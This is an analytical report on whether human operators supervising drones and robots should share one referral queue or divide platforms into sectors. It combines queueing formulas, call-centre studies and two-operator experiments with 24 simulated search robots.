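# Shared queues for human review across operator teams: efficiency gains and coordination costs

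## Shared queues and the gain that queueing theory predicts

Drones, ground robots and driverless cars work mostly on their own, but sometimes their software cannot settle a case and a person has to decide. In this report, a platform is any such machine, a referral is a case it passes on, and an operator is a person who answers referrals or supervises one or more platforms. When several operators work together, the way referrals are divided among them affects how long a platform waits for an answer. Most of the theory comes from telephone engineering and call centres, where the same question arose decades earlier about dividing calls among lines and callers among agents.

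Suppose a surveillance drone is watching a supply road at night. Its image classifier labels most of what the camera picks up as truck, animal or empty ground, but flags a shape beside the road that fits none of its categories well. The drone sends the image and its position to a command post, where an operator has to decide whether the shape is a buried device, a farmer's pump or nothing. The drone circles until the operator answers, and a convoy may be waiting behind it.

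Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a simulated task of this kind, built by US Navy researchers. One operator defends an oil rig with a mixed team of unmanned aircraft, surface vessels and underwater vehicles. When a surface vessel reaches an unknown contact, a picture appears on the operator's screen and the operator declares the contact friend or foe. The researchers modeled the tasks as customers in a waiting line, and the operator, the software agents and the vehicles as the servers that handle them. This makes it possible to apply a century of results on waiting lines to the task.

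Several operators on duty can divide referrals in two basic ways. Under sector assignment, each operator serves a fixed set of platforms and has a separate queue. In a shared pool, any operator may serve any platform, so all referrals form one queue. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, predicts shorter waits in the shared pool. The pooling gain is the reduction in waiting time from merging separate queues, with the same staff and the same work. The coordination cost, which counts against this gain, is the time and errors that arise only because several people share the work. The standard formulas omit this cost, so the predicted gain has to be corrected for it afterwards.

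### Idle time beside a backlog

Utilisation is the share of an operator's time spent working. An operator who receives 48 referrals an hour and needs an average of a minute for each is busy for 48 minutes in 60, a utilisation of 80 percent. Queues form despite the twelve spare minutes because referrals arrive in clumps, some take much longer than others, and an operator cannot use idle time in a quiet spell to review referrals that have not yet arrived.

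The usual model makes simple assumptions about both kinds of unevenness. Referrals arrive at random and independently of one another, at a steady average rate. Handling times follow an exponential distribution, which means that most cases take less than the average time and a few take several times as long. Operators take cases in order of arrival. Queueing theorists call this model M/M/1 for one operator and M/M/s for s operators who share a queue.

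When two such operators each cover their own sector at 80 percent utilisation, the M/M/1 model predicts that each is idle 20 percent of the time and has at least one referral waiting behind the one in hand 64 percent of the time (0.8 squared). Because the sectors run independently, one operator is idle while a referral waits for the other about 26 percent of the time (2 × 0.20 × 0.64). Pooling removes this waste because no operator in a shared pool is idle while a case is waiting.

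### The waiting formulas

Let τ be the mean handling time and r the utilisation. For one operator with a separate queue, the mean wait before the operator starts on a referral is

wait = τ × r / (1 − r)

and the mean total time, wait plus handling, is τ / (1 − r). The term 1 − r is the operator's slack, and because it stands in the denominator, waits grow steeply as utilisation nears 100 percent. With one-minute handling the mean wait is 1 minute at 50 percent utilisation, 4 minutes at 80 percent and 19 minutes at 95 percent.

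For s operators with a shared queue, the first step is the probability that an arriving referral finds everyone busy. The formula for it carries the name of Agner Krarup Erlang, the Danish engineer who worked on telephone traffic, and is known as Erlang C. Write a for the total work on offer, measured in operators, so that a = s × r. Then

C = A / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aˢ⁻¹/(s−1)! + A), where A = (aˢ/s!) × s/(s − a)

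and the mean wait is C × τ / (s − a). For two operators this collapses to something one can work by hand:

C = 2r² / (1 + r), wait = τ × r² / (1 − r²), total time = τ / (1 − r²)

Two operators with a mean handling time of one minute and 80 percent utilisation handle 96 referrals an hour between them. With separate queues, the mean wait is 0.8/0.2, or 4 minutes. With the same staff, referrals and effort per referral, a shared queue reduces the mean wait to 0.64/0.36, or 1.78 minutes.

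Sharing a queue shortens waits much more than it reduces their number. Under sector assignment, 80 percent of referrals find their operator busy; in the shared pool, 71 percent find both operators busy. But a referral that has to wait now waits 2.5 minutes on average instead of 5, because two people are working through the line ahead of it. The share of referrals that wait more than ten minutes falls the most, from about 11 percent with separate queues to 1.3 percent with a shared one. For a drone with limited fuel, these long waits may matter more than the averages.

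Van Dijk and van der Sluis (2008) point out in *To Pool or Not to Pool in Call Centers* that, for two operators, the ratio of the shared wait to the separate wait is r / (1 + r), where r is utilisation. This ratio is always below one half, so pooling two identical queues always saves more than half of the waiting time. The proportional saving shrinks as utilisation rises, from two thirds at 50 percent to barely more than half at 95 percent, but the saving in minutes grows because the waits are much longer.

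Larger pools shorten the mean wait further, to about 45 seconds with four operators on one queue and about 12 seconds with ten, at the same 80 percent utilisation. Teams can also use the gain to handle more referrals instead of shortening waits. Two pooled operators could accept about 107 referrals an hour, up from 96, before their mean wait rose back to the 4 minutes of the separate queues.

Smith and Whitt (1981), in *Resource Sharing for Efficiency in Traffic Systems*, proved more generally that merging two queues never raises the mean delay, whatever the number of servers and the arrival rate in each group, as long as both groups have the same distribution of handling times. They remark that telephone engineers had long accepted the principle and often assumed that a proof was trivial or already in print. One of their arguments compares a merged system with a pair of separate systems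 when both contain the same number of cases. New cases arrive at the same rate in both. Cases never leave the separate systems faster than the merged one, and sometimes leave more slowly, because one group may have an idle server while the other has a line. The separate systems therefore tend to hold more cases, which means a longer average delay.

The theorem applies to the average wait over all cases, so merging queues can still lengthen the wait for some of them. Suppose one sector's operator is at 95 percent utilisation and the neighbouring operator is at 30 percent. With separate queues, referrals wait an average of 19 minutes in the busy sector and 26 seconds in the quiet one. With a merged queue, the average wait is 38 seconds for both. The overall average falls far more than in the balanced case, but referrals from the quiet sector wait about 50 percent longer than before. A commander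 who has deliberately kept one sector lightly loaded, because answers there are urgent, would lose some of that speed.

### How much extra handling time the gain can absorb

The analysis so far assumes that a referral needs the same minute of work whoever picks it up. In a shared pool, the operator may never have seen the platform before, and may have to read back through its recent track or ask a colleague what has happened. Suppose sharing multiplies the mean handling time by a factor k, so that k = 1.10 means cases take ten percent longer on average.

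The extra work counts twice, since each case takes longer and the operators are also busier, with utilisation rising from r to r × k. Measure time in units of the original handling time. The mean total time for two pooled operators is then

k / (1 − r²k²)

against 1 / (1 − r) for two operators with separate queues and no overhead. Setting the two equal and clearing the fractions gives a quadratic equation in k,

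r²k² + (1 − r)k − 1 = 0

whose positive root is the break-even value:

k = [√((1 − r)² + 4r²) − (1 − r)] / (2r²)

If the overhead exceeds this value, the same two people answer sooner with separate queues. The table works it out for a one-minute referral.

| Utilisation before overhead | Total time, separate queues | Total time, shared queue, no overhead | Saving | Break-even k | Overhead that cancels the gain |
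|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 min | 1.04 min | 0.21 min | 1.18 | 11 seconds |
| 50% | 2.00 min | 1.33 min | 0.67 min | 1.24 | 14 seconds |
| 80% | 5.00 min | 2.78 min | 2.22 min | 1.10 | 6 seconds |
| 95% | 20.00 min | 10.26 min | 9.74 min | 1.03 | 1.5 seconds |

At 95 percent utilisation, pooling two operators' queues saves almost ten minutes per referral, but an extra second and a half of handling cancels the saving. Near full load, the total time per referral is roughly the handling time divided by the slack, which is the share of operators' time left free. Pooling two operators roughly halves the total time, and any overhead that uses up half of the slack doubles it again. At 95 percent utilisation the slack is 5 percent, so an overhead of about 2.5 percent is enough. At 50 percent utilisation there is far more slack to use up.

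Past break-even, performance worsens sharply. Once k reaches 1/r, the operators can no longer keep up with the work and the shared queue grows without limit. This happens at an overhead of 25 percent when utilisation is 80 percent, and at just over 5 percent when utilisation is 95 percent.

The tolerance for overhead also falls when operators are less busy. It peaks at exactly 25 percent when utilisation is 40 percent, then shrinks towards zero as utilisation drops, because there is little waiting left to remove while the overhead still applies to every case. Counting only the wait before someone picks up the referral barely changes the results in the middle of the range. At 80 percent utilisation, the break-even overhead is 11 percent instead of 10 percent.

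At moderate load, a shared pool is a fairly safe choice even if it is somewhat inefficient. Near saturation, where a post considering pooling because of overload would be, pooling offers the largest gain but tolerates the least inefficiency. This calculation covers only two operators. Larger pools gain more, so they can offset more inefficiency, but they reach the same limit at k = 1/r.

### Where merging fails on paper

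In *Perspectives on Queues* (1987), Rothkopf and Rech argued that combining queues, particularly queues of people, may sometimes be counterproductive. Their reasons include customers' reactions, higher costs and longer service times in the combined queue, and "jockeying", in which people in separate lines move to whichever is going faster. If a waiting case can move to the operator who comes free first, no operator stays idle for long while another has a backlog, so separate queues already get most of the gain from pooling. Referrals cannot switch queues themselves, but an operator who takes a case from an overloaded neighbour has the same effect. Rothkopf and Rech also noted that nobody had published a before-and-after study of a merged queue, so the standard advice rested on calculation.

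Merging queues can also fail for reasons unrelated to reviewers' behavior. Smith and Whitt's theorem requires both groups to have the same distribution of handling times, and they show that merging can do great harm without this condition. In one of their examples, two single-server systems each hold one case on average, but one of them receives rare and very long cases. As those cases become rarer and longer, the average in each separate system stays the same, but the average number of cases in the merged system grows without bound. This happens because a few long cases occupy both servers while short ones wait behind them.

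Van Dijk and van der Sluis give a realistic example in which merging two queues lengthens the average wait. One operator receives 50 jobs an hour that take exactly one minute each, and another receives 5 jobs an hour that take exactly ten minutes each, so both are busy 83 percent of the time. With separate queues, the short jobs wait 2.50 minutes on average and the long ones 25 minutes, which gives an average of 4.55 minutes over all jobs. When the operators share one queue, the average wait is 6.15 minutes for both types of job.

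The reason is that the merged queue has far more varied handling times than either queue had alone, and variety lengthens waits. Van Dijk and van der Sluis separate the two forces. Let m be the ratio of long to short handling times, in a case like this one where the two streams bring equal amounts of work. The shared wait divided by the average separate wait is then approximately

[(m + 1)² / 4m] × [r / (1 + r)]

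The second bracket is the gain from pooling identical jobs, which is always below one half. The first is the penalty for mixing jobs of different lengths, which equals 1 when all jobs are alike and about 3 when long jobs take ten times as long as short ones. With two operators and fixed handling times, merging shortens the average wait at any load if the ratio of long to short handling times is 5 or less, but it shortens the wait for both kinds of job only if the ratio is 3 or less. Merging becomes slowly more favourable as the groups grow. In their simulations with a ratio of 10 and 90 percent utilisation, groups of ten operators each still did slightly worse merged than apart, and groups of twenty did equally well either way.

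Review desks are likely to have this kind of mixture. Deciding whether a blurred shape is a cow takes seconds, while deciding whether a building is in civilian use may require watching a quarter of an hour of old footage. Nehme (2009), in *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, found a related effect in a simulation of an operator supervising several kinds of unmanned vehicle. The simulation was based on queueing theory and tested against online experiments. When heterogeneity in service times exceeded 40 percent, vehicles waited longer on average.

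Van Dijk and van der Sluis found rules that work better than either fully merging the queues or strictly separating them. For the same two operators, one with short jobs and one with long jobs, they tried three kinds of partial sharing. Under two-way overflow, each operator takes the other type of job only when none of their own is waiting. Under one-way overflow, the long-job operator may help with short jobs, but the short-job operator never takes long ones. The best threshold rule lets an operator help only when the other line has reached a set length, and gives priority to a type whose line has grown too long.

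| Arrangement | Short jobs wait | Long jobs wait | Average over all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully shared queue | 6.15 min | 6.15 min | 6.15 min |
| Separate queues | 2.50 min | 25.00 min | 4.55 min |
| Two-way overflow | 3.66 min | 8.58 min | 4.11 min |
| One-way overflow | 1.80 min | 25.20 min | 3.92 min |
| Best threshold rule | 2.24 min | 10.03 min | 2.95 min |

The right-hand column counts every job equally, and 91 percent of the jobs are short. If lives depend on the long referrals, the column for long jobs matters most, and there the fully shared queue has the best figure, although it has the worst in the right-hand column. *Pooling is not the answer* examines such rules further. Giving priority to short jobs improves the overall average, while a threshold rule that favours long jobs can beat the fully shared queue for both kinds, though only slightly.

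A Dutch case shows that a little sharing may be enough. The motoring club ANWB considered linking its four regional call centres so that a caller who could not reach an agent at once would go to another region. According to van Dijk and van der Sluis, the centres answered 73 percent of calls within 30 seconds when separate. Instant overflow raised this to 98 percent, but 60 percent of all calls then went to agents who knew less about the caller's region. Letting a call overflow only after 28 seconds gave 96 percent, with 20 percent of calls leaving their region. The delay thus cut the number of calls that reached a less suitable agent by two-thirds, while lowering the share answered within 30 seconds by two points. That looks like a good trade for a command post, where each such call would be a referral handled by someone unfamiliar with the sector.

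Teams can also get the gain by keeping their queues separate and choosing which queue each case joins. *Comparison of Policies for Routing Customers to Parallel Queueing Systems* analyses two groups of servers, each with its own queue, where a router sends every arrival irrevocably to one of them. Its upper bound shows that the best routing policy would give delays almost identical to those of a merged system. In simulations, sending each arrival to the queue with the shortest expected delay always came close to the best policy. Applied to referrals, this rule would assign each case to one operator on arrival. That is a step towards ownership, meaning that one identified person is responsible for a case until it is closed or handed over. The rule would still send platforms to operators who do not know them, and it depends on a decent estimate of the wait in each queue.

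### Assumptions that human teams break

The two-operator formulas rest on assumptions that fail for people. They assume that operators are equally skilled and work with constant effort, that referrals arrive independently, and that transferring a referral takes no time or effort.

Sharing a queue can delay some cases when reviewers differ in skill. Suppose an experienced analyst settles a case in one minute on average and a new one needs five. If a case arrives while the experienced analyst is busy and the new one is free, a shared queue gives it to the new analyst, who finishes in five minutes on average. Waiting for the experienced analyst would have taken about two. Smith and Whitt observe that counterexamples to the benefit of sharing are easy to find when servers differ in speed and cases can wait. Training every analyst to handle every type of case is one remedy, but it may be more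 than a team needs. Van Dijk and van der Sluis cite work on call centres by Wallace and Whitt which suggests that agents should have a limited range of skills, perhaps only two.

The assumption that people work equally hard in shared and separate queues has the best measurements against it. In *Impact of Queue Configuration on Service Time*, Wang and Zhou studied a Shanghai supermarket where checkout lines for one cashier alternated with lines shared by several. They matched till records with video of the queues. At equal queue length, service took about 10.7 percent longer in shared queues, which Wang and Zhou attribute mainly to social loafing, the tendency to ease off when others share the load. The net slowdown was 6.86 percent, because the shared queues were also longer and cashiers speed up when the line is long.

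These slowdowns have a large effect in the break-even formula. At 80 percent utilisation, a net slowdown of 6.86 percent gives two pooled operators a total time of 3.97 minutes, compared with 2.78 without the slowdown and 5.00 for separate queues, so more than half of the gain is lost. At 90 percent utilisation the pool is already slower than separate queues, and with the full 10.7 percent slowdown it is slightly slower even at 80 percent. Wang and Zhou similarly find in their model that where loafing is strong, pooling does most harm at very high and very low load. Cashiers are only loosely comparable to people who judge drone footage, and an operator who believes that a life depends on the answer may not loaf at all. The finding is still relevant because the effect was this large in a job so simple that there is little else to slow it down.

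Researchers who modelled "customer ownership" similarly suggest in Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that people may feel more obligation and accountability towards customers in their own line than towards an indiscriminate pool. Purdue University's *In the Queue* summarises a study of queue design in which servers worked faster when they could see their queue better, whether or not it was shared. That points to a cheap remedy, a screen that shows every operator the waiting referrals.

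The independence of arrivals matters because pooling lets reviewers handle one sector's rush during another's lull. In an extreme case, every event on the ground triggers one referral in each of two sectors at the same instant, as a smoke plume in view of two drones might. Each sector by itself still has a 4-minute mean wait at 80 percent utilisation, but the shared queue's mean wait rises from 1.78 minutes to 2.93, which cuts the pooling gain by about half. Military referrals probably arrive together more often than telephone calls do, since an attack or a change of weather reaches many platforms at once.

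Arrivals can also depend on the queue. A drone sends no new referrals while it circles waiting for an answer, so with a small fleet the queue cannot grow indefinitely, and the formulas overstate the wait near full load. Smith and Whitt exclude such closed systems from their theorem and say that counterexamples are easy to construct for them. Nehme's simulation has separate processes for independent and dependent arrivals, and also lets the operator's actions trigger events.

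The last assumption, free transfer, is that any operator can pick up any case without taking extra time. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, break down the time that one person spends on one robot. The operator first decides which robot to attend to, then orients to its situation, works out what instruction to give, and enters it through the interface. An operator who has followed the same robot for an hour can shorten the orienting, but one who receives it from a shared queue has to do all of it, and the break-even table allows about six seconds per one-minute case at 80 percent utilisation. A handoff, the transfer of a platform or case and responsibility for it from one person to another, also takes the time of the person who hands it over.

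Crandall and Cummings also count a kind of waiting that the queue formulas leave out. Besides waiting in line, a robot may sit in a degraded state because the operator has lost situation awareness, meaning knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to follow. The robot then waits because nobody has noticed that it needs help. In a model where every referral joins the queue as soon as it arises, this wait is always zero, so merging the queues cannot shorten it.

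## Two operators and 24 robots: shared pool against assigned robots

Experiments with pairs of operators and 24 simulated robots have tested whether the gain from pooling appears when people do the work. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University published several of these experiments between 2009 and 2011, and a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) then ran its own version on the same software. Both groups compared a shared pool of all 24 robots with sector assignment, which gave each operator 12.

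### The search task

The robots search for victims in an office building full of chairs, desks and bricks. The simulator, USARSim, recreates the camera pictures and laser readings that real robots would send back. Each operator has a display with a small picture from each robot's camera, a large window for the robot the operator is handling, and a map that the robots build from their laser scans.

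When a victim appears in one of the small pictures, the operator has to notice, select that robot, stop it or drive it back until the victim is in view again, work out where the robot is, and mark the victim's position on the map. If the robot drives on before anyone reacts, the victim leaves the picture and counts as missed.

The task has no referrals in the strict sense, because the operators have to spot the victims themselves. The time that a victim is on screen unnoticed is therefore part of the wait. Sharing may shorten this part too, since when two people watch the same 24 pictures, one may notice a victim that the other overlooks. The Pittsburgh researchers call this the redundant observer advantage. But an operator with 12 pictures can give each one more attention and may come to know one part of the building well.

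### From manual to automated navigation

In *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (Lewis, Wang and colleagues, 2009), operators navigated the robots by giving each one a series of waypoints, or map positions to drive to in turn, while also watching the cameras. The group had already found that controlling 12 robots this way took a single operator to the limit or beyond it. Pairs with assigned robots did marginally better than pairs who shared all 24, searching larger regions but finding no more victims.

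For operators this close to their limit, a modest coordination cost would produce roughly the small advantage seen for assigned robots. But the difference is weak evidence against sharing, because it was marginal and concerned the area searched, which matters less than finding victims.

The group then automated navigation, which had been the hardest part of the task. Single operators who only watched 12 cameras for victims had found twice as many victims as those who also navigated, and had reported a much lower workload. In the automated version, each robot plans the route that should reveal most about unexplored parts of the map and sends the plan to nearby robots so that they search elsewhere. Operators can still drive a robot by hand when it gets stuck.

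*Teams for Teams* (2010) tested pairs of operators in four conditions, with either assigned robots or a shared pool, and either waypoints or automated navigation. Automation improved performance, but the effects of team organisation were "equivocal". Lewis and colleagues (2011), in *Process and performance in human-robot teams*, add that automation may weaken situation awareness. According to the MIT group's summary of that article, the two team structures did not differ significantly in performance, and operators who shared robots had a slightly lower workload.

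The Pittsburgh researchers had expected a clearer result. Wang, Lewis and Chien (2010), in *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, argue that automated navigation should especially favour a shared pool. An operator who switches to an unfamiliar robot loses situation awareness, but if the robot finds its own way, the loss affects only the marking of victims. They also expected sharing to help most with robots that needed rescuing, since either operator could respond while the other was busy. But the automated robots explored just as large an area without human help. Calls for assistance, the part of this task most like a queue of referrals, had little influence on the results. The experiments are therefore better evidence about two people watching the same screens than about two people answering the same queue.

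### Thirty pairs with a shared pool

Wang and colleagues looked more closely at the two shared-pool conditions of the four-condition study, with 15 pairs in each. The 60 participants came from the University of Pittsburgh community, and none had controlled robots before. They trained for 30 minutes and then searched for 25 minutes. The researchers told each pair they were a team with a joint score and let them decide how to work together.

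| Average per pair | Automated navigation | Manual waypoints |
|---|---|---|
| Victims found | 15.86 | 12.33 |
| Area explored (square metres) | 730 | 639 |
| Victims that left a camera's view unmarked | 69.7 | 43.1 |
| Seconds from selecting a robot to marking the victim | 31.4 | 18.6 |

All four differences are statistically significant. Automation helped mainly because the robots kept moving. Pairs who navigated by hand left an average of 7.66 robots standing after one set of waypoints and gave 4.26 robots none. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in victims per square metre and concluded that the extra victims came only from the larger area. The averages fit that conclusion only loosely, since the area grew by 14 percent and the number of victims by 29 percent.

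The automated pairs also marked victims more accurately but missed far more of them. At the paper's victim density, the area they explored held about 21 victims, so the 70 misses mean that the same victims passed through several cameras without anyone marking them. Wang and colleagues take the misses and the longer marking times as signs of poorer situation awareness, which may have been hidden in the overall score because automation freed some of the operators' attention. An operator who has not planned a robot's route has to work out where the robot is before marking a victim, much like one who receives an unfamiliar robot from a shared queue.

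Some pairs used joint control, in which both operators worked with all 24 robots. Others used split control, dividing the robots between them, which amounts to sector assignment by private agreement. Wang and colleagues put the remaining pairs in a "mixed" group, which they describe in one place as pairs with a main operator and an assistant, and in another as pairs who alternated between the two strategies.

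| Strategy | Automated navigation | Manual waypoints | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Mixed | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Split | 3 | 9 | 12 |

Of the 30 pairs who could share every robot, 12 chose not to. The comparison is therefore between pairs who were allowed to share and pairs who were not, and some of those with permission worked much like those without it. This would make any real difference between sharing robots and dividing them look smaller than it is.

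Joint pairs found more victims than split pairs (p = 0.012) and marked them more accurately (p = 0.045), but they also missed more (p = 0.001). *Teams organization and performance in multi-human/multi-robot teams* (2010) concludes in its abstract, from such results, that team organisation favoured pairs who shared authority over the robots. This seems to conflict with "equivocal", but the two conclusions may rest on different comparisons. The four-condition study compared structures that the experimenters imposed, while the analysis of strategies compared pairs that had chosen their own.

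The second comparison is hard to interpret because pairs chose their own strategy. Eight of the 11 joint pairs had automated navigation, against three of the 12 split pairs. Automated pairs in general found more victims, marked them more accurately and missed more of them, and joint pairs differed from split pairs in the same three ways. If strategy made no difference and each pair scored the average for its type of navigation, joint pairs would still have found about 14.9 victims and missed about 62, while split pairs would have found about 13.2 and missed about 50. Judging by the published test statistic and the usual spread between pairs, the actual gap in victims found was about three and a half, so differences in navigation could account for up to half of it.

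Better evidence for joint control comes from the number of victims found per square metre explored. Wang and colleagues analysed this with strategy and navigation as separate factors, and strategy still made a difference (p = 0.042). Joint pairs found 0.021 victims per square metre with automated navigation and 0.023 with manual navigation, in a building that held 0.029 per square metre. This suggests that two people searching the same pictures search more thoroughly, as the redundant observer argument predicts. But the figure for manual navigation comes from three pairs, and the pairs who chose joint control may have differed from the rest in ability or in how well they got on.

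Wang and colleagues also found that pairs who shared robots later deleted nearly half of the marks they had placed on the map, whereas pairs with assigned robots deleted about 16 percent. They attribute this to confusion in marking. Operators had to place each of these marks, notice that it was wrong or redundant, and remove it. In a command post, where the equivalent of a mark may be a decision to stop a convoy, colleagues would have less time to discover and undo such mistakes.

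### The MIT experiment

*Teamwork in Controlling Multiple Robots* (Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli, 2012) reports a second experiment with the same simulator. *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Gao, Cummings and Solovey, 2014) describes a simulation built with data from that experiment. The 48 participants worked in pairs, 12 with a shared pool and 12 with sectors. All the robots navigated automatically, but operators could take over and drive them. Operators in a pool saw every robot's video, with a label showing whether their partner was driving that robot. Operators with sectors saw the positions of their partner's robots on the map but not their video. Partners sat in the same room and could talk freely.

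Each pair completed three 25-minute sessions, in varying order, that differed in how the system prompted operators to switch robots. One session had no prompts. In another, a message and a beep suggested switching after 30 seconds with the same robot, but the operator could ignore them. In the remaining session, the system switched the operator to another randomly chosen robot five seconds after the message. The 30-second limit came from earlier work on visual search, in which the chance of finding a target declined after about 26 seconds.

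The two structures did not differ significantly in victims found, victims missed, wrongly placed marks or area explored. With each pair's first session excluded because of a learning effect, sector pairs did best without prompts, finding 22.8 victims on average, and pool pairs did best when the system forced them to switch, finding 22.6. The researchers suggest that forced switching may keep pool operators from fixating on one robot.

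With 12 pairs for each structure and a spread of about four victims between pairs, the experiment could reliably detect only a gap of at least roughly four or five victims. The building also held a fixed number of victims, so new ones became harder to find as the session went on. Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli acknowledge that this could hide a faster team's advantage. The result rules out a large benefit or loss from sharing, but not a moderate one.

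The measure closest to the waiting time in queueing theory is the time from a victim's appearance on a camera to the mark on the map. It covers the time before anyone notices, the time before someone is free, and the handling itself. Team structure had no significant effect on this measure or on the time from selecting a robot to marking the victim, so there was no sign that operators in a pool handled each case more slowly because the robot was new to them. Prompts affected only the sector pairs, who took an average of 88 seconds from appearance to mark with suggested switching, 103 without prompts and 129 with forced switching. The researchers suspect that forced switching interrupted operators, who then needed time to regain situation awareness. In a pool, a partner could start on the victim in the meantime.

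### Talk, workload and backup

Pool pairs talked for an average of 178 seconds per session, and sector pairs for 53. The difference of about two minutes is about 8 percent of the 1,500-second session and about 11 percent of the 1,167 seconds that a sector operator spent driving robots by hand. Pool operators drove for 111 seconds less. For two operators at 80 percent utilisation, about 10 percent of extra handling time cancels the pooling gain, so the extra talk was large enough to explain why no gain appeared. This comparison is rough, because people can talk and drive at the same time and a simulated robot keeps searching while it waits.

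Pairs who talked more made fewer errors (a correlation of −0.31), though this held only for pool pairs and not for sector pairs. Pool pairs also tended to delete more marks, 8.3 per session against 6.0, a difference just short of significance. Gao and colleagues infer that partners in a pool checked and corrected each other. But some of the deletions came from both partners marking the same victim, which only pool pairs could do, so part of the checking fixed a problem that the pool had created. The correlation accounts for about a tenth of the variation in errors, and it may partly reflect differences in skill between pairs. The amount of talk varied greatly, and some pairs said nothing.

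Operators in a pool rated their workload lower on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire with six scales. The difference was clearest for frustration and effort. Gao and colleagues explain it by backup behaviour, in which one team member does or corrects part of another's work. They note that the gap between the two partners' numbers of victims was wider in pool pairs, but the more heavily burdened partner had a lower workload than in sector pairs. A stronger operator could take more cases to relieve a weaker one.

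The results favour backup over loafing as the explanation. Loafing, where one partner eases off because the other is there, would also widen the gap in victims and lower the effort ratings. But it should make the busier partner feel more burdened, and instead the highest rating in each pair fell.

The published test of the workload finding appears to treat the three ratings from each of the 48 participants as if they came from 144 different people, since only that number fits the effect size that Gao and colleagues report. Ratings by the same person in the same kind of team are not independent, so the reported p-value of 0.042 overstates the evidence. When the 2012 paper averaged the ratings within each pair, the two structures did not differ significantly. The difference in talking time is more convincing because it is large, and it has an obvious cause.

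### A simulation of the pair

Gao and colleagues built a discrete-event simulation to add help, correction and conversation to the queueing model. The simulation jumps from one event to the next and draws the times between them at random. The researchers took most of the distributions from the experiment.

In the simulation, a case is created and enters a queue when a victim appears in a robot's camera. Each robot can have only one case open at a time, and the wait for its next case begins when the current one ends, so arrivals slow down when the operators fall behind. A case that waits too long leaves the queue and counts as a missed victim. Some robots start near more victims than others, so each has its own arrival rate. Each case is also linked to one of 34 victims, so a marked victim can appear again in another camera.

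When an operator is free, they take a case from a queue. With sectors, robots 1 to 12 have one queue and robots 13 to 24 have another, and each operator draws from only one. With a pool, both operators share a single queue. The handling time is random, but a prompt to switch can cut it off at 30 seconds. This always happens under forced switching and happens with a probability of 0.7 under suggested switching. When the operator finishes, the program randomly sets whether the mark is right or wrong.

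In the simulation, talking lengthens whatever task is in progress. It also raises the probability that an operator who comes across a victim with a wrong mark will correct it, from p to p + p′. Operators in a pool can correct their partner's marks as well as their own. Sector pairs talk at a base rate that Gao and colleagues estimated from the experiment. Pool pairs talk at that rate and also when they divide up tasks and correct errors.

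The researchers ran the program a thousand times for each combination of team structure and prompting, and found no significant difference between its output and the experimental results. Gao and Cummings, in *Using Discrete Event Simulation to Model Multi-Robot Multi-Operator Teamwork*, had reported similar preliminary agreement for an earlier version. The test is lenient because the distributions came from the same participants whose scores the program reproduced, and with so few pairs it could miss moderate errors in the model. Gao (2013), in *Modeling Teamwork of Multi-Human Multi-Agent Teams*, lists validation on an independent data set as future work. The simulation is most useful for showing how uneven load and uneven effort affect each team structure, and less useful for predicting numbers in a new setting.

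### When one operator has more to do

Gao and colleagues first used the simulation to vary where the victims appeared. In the original version, half of them appeared to robots 1 to 12 and half to robots 13 to 24. The new version drew the number in the first group at random, so some runs had nearly all the victims on one side. With sectors, the first operator's share of the work rose in step with the number of victims on that side, and the other operator could not help even when idle. With a pool, the victims' location did not affect who did the work.

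In the pool, whoever is free takes the next case, so the split of work between the partners varied more from run to run than it did with sectors. When the victims fall evenly on both sides, sector assignment already guarantees an even split, and a pool can only make it less even. The pool does better when the load is unpredictable, because the partners can back each other up.

In the next scenario, one operator took two to six times as long as the other to handle each case. With sectors, the slower operator was busy for about three times as long as the faster one and had nearly as many cases. With a pool, the slower operator was busy for about one and a half times as long and handled far fewer cases, because the faster operator took the rest. The number of victims found changed little under either structure, but missed victims rose more slowly in the pool. Sector assignment was worse here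 because it commits half of all cases to the slower operator, although sharing a queue with a slow colleague can also delay some cases.

Finally, the researchers simulated a partner who sometimes stops working. Whenever the partner had no task, they ignored the queue for five seconds with a probability of between 0.2 and 0.6. In a pool, the other operator picked up the cases that arrived during these pauses, and had more to do when the pauses were more frequent.

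Whether the pool still balances the work better then depends on how uneven the arrivals are. Gao and colleagues compare the larger of the two operators' shares under each structure. In an invented example, the pauses leave the conscientious operator with 58 percent of the cases in a pool, wherever the victims are. With sectors, that operator has 50 percent if the victims fall evenly, so sector assignment is fairer. If four fifths of the victims are on that operator's side, the sector share is 80 percent and the pool is fairer. The pool becomes fairer once the sector share passes 58 percent. The more often the partner pauses, the more uneven the arrivals have to be before the pool is fairer.

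Gao and colleagues report how the cases were divided in all three scenarios, but they report missed victims only for the slower partner and do not report how long victims waited. A commander who cares about delay would also want waiting times, because the queue can be long even when the work is evenly divided.

The simulated pauses are also mild, lasting five seconds and beginning only when the operator is not working on a task. The simulation does not include slower work on the tasks themselves, although the Shanghai cashiers who shared a line took longer to serve each customer.

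### Student pairs and operational teams

Most participants in the MIT experiment were students, and 20 of the 24 pairs were strangers to each other. They had 15 minutes of training, none of it about communication, and the learning effect shows that they were still improving during the test. Professional operators would know the interface and would probably have set phrases for claiming a robot or passing one on, which should make talking less of a burden. They may also work at more similar speeds, which would leave smaller differences for backup behaviour to even out. So it is hard to say whether training would make a shared pool look better or worse compared with sectors.

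Some pairs worked out their own procedures. They divided the robots by number or location beforehand but left the plan open to change, or they called out a robot's number each time they took one. Gao and colleagues note that this reduced coordination effort while still letting operators help each other. These procedures resemble the overflow rules from call centres. The experiments did not impose such a rule on any group, so its effect on performance is unknown.

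Team size is a larger gap in the evidence. Two operators form one pair who may need to talk, four form six pairs, and ten form 45. The predicted saving in waiting time also grows with the size of the pool, and neither group measured whether it grows faster than the work of coordinating. Gao and colleagues expect coordination to become harder and more burdensome in larger teams and name teams of three or more as future work. They also cite a study of six-person teams in a simulated military operation, in which teams performed better when they needed less coordination and communicated less. In their own study, pairs made fewer errors when they talked more. Both findings can be true if talking helps people catch mistakes but teams perform worse when their structure requires a lot of it.

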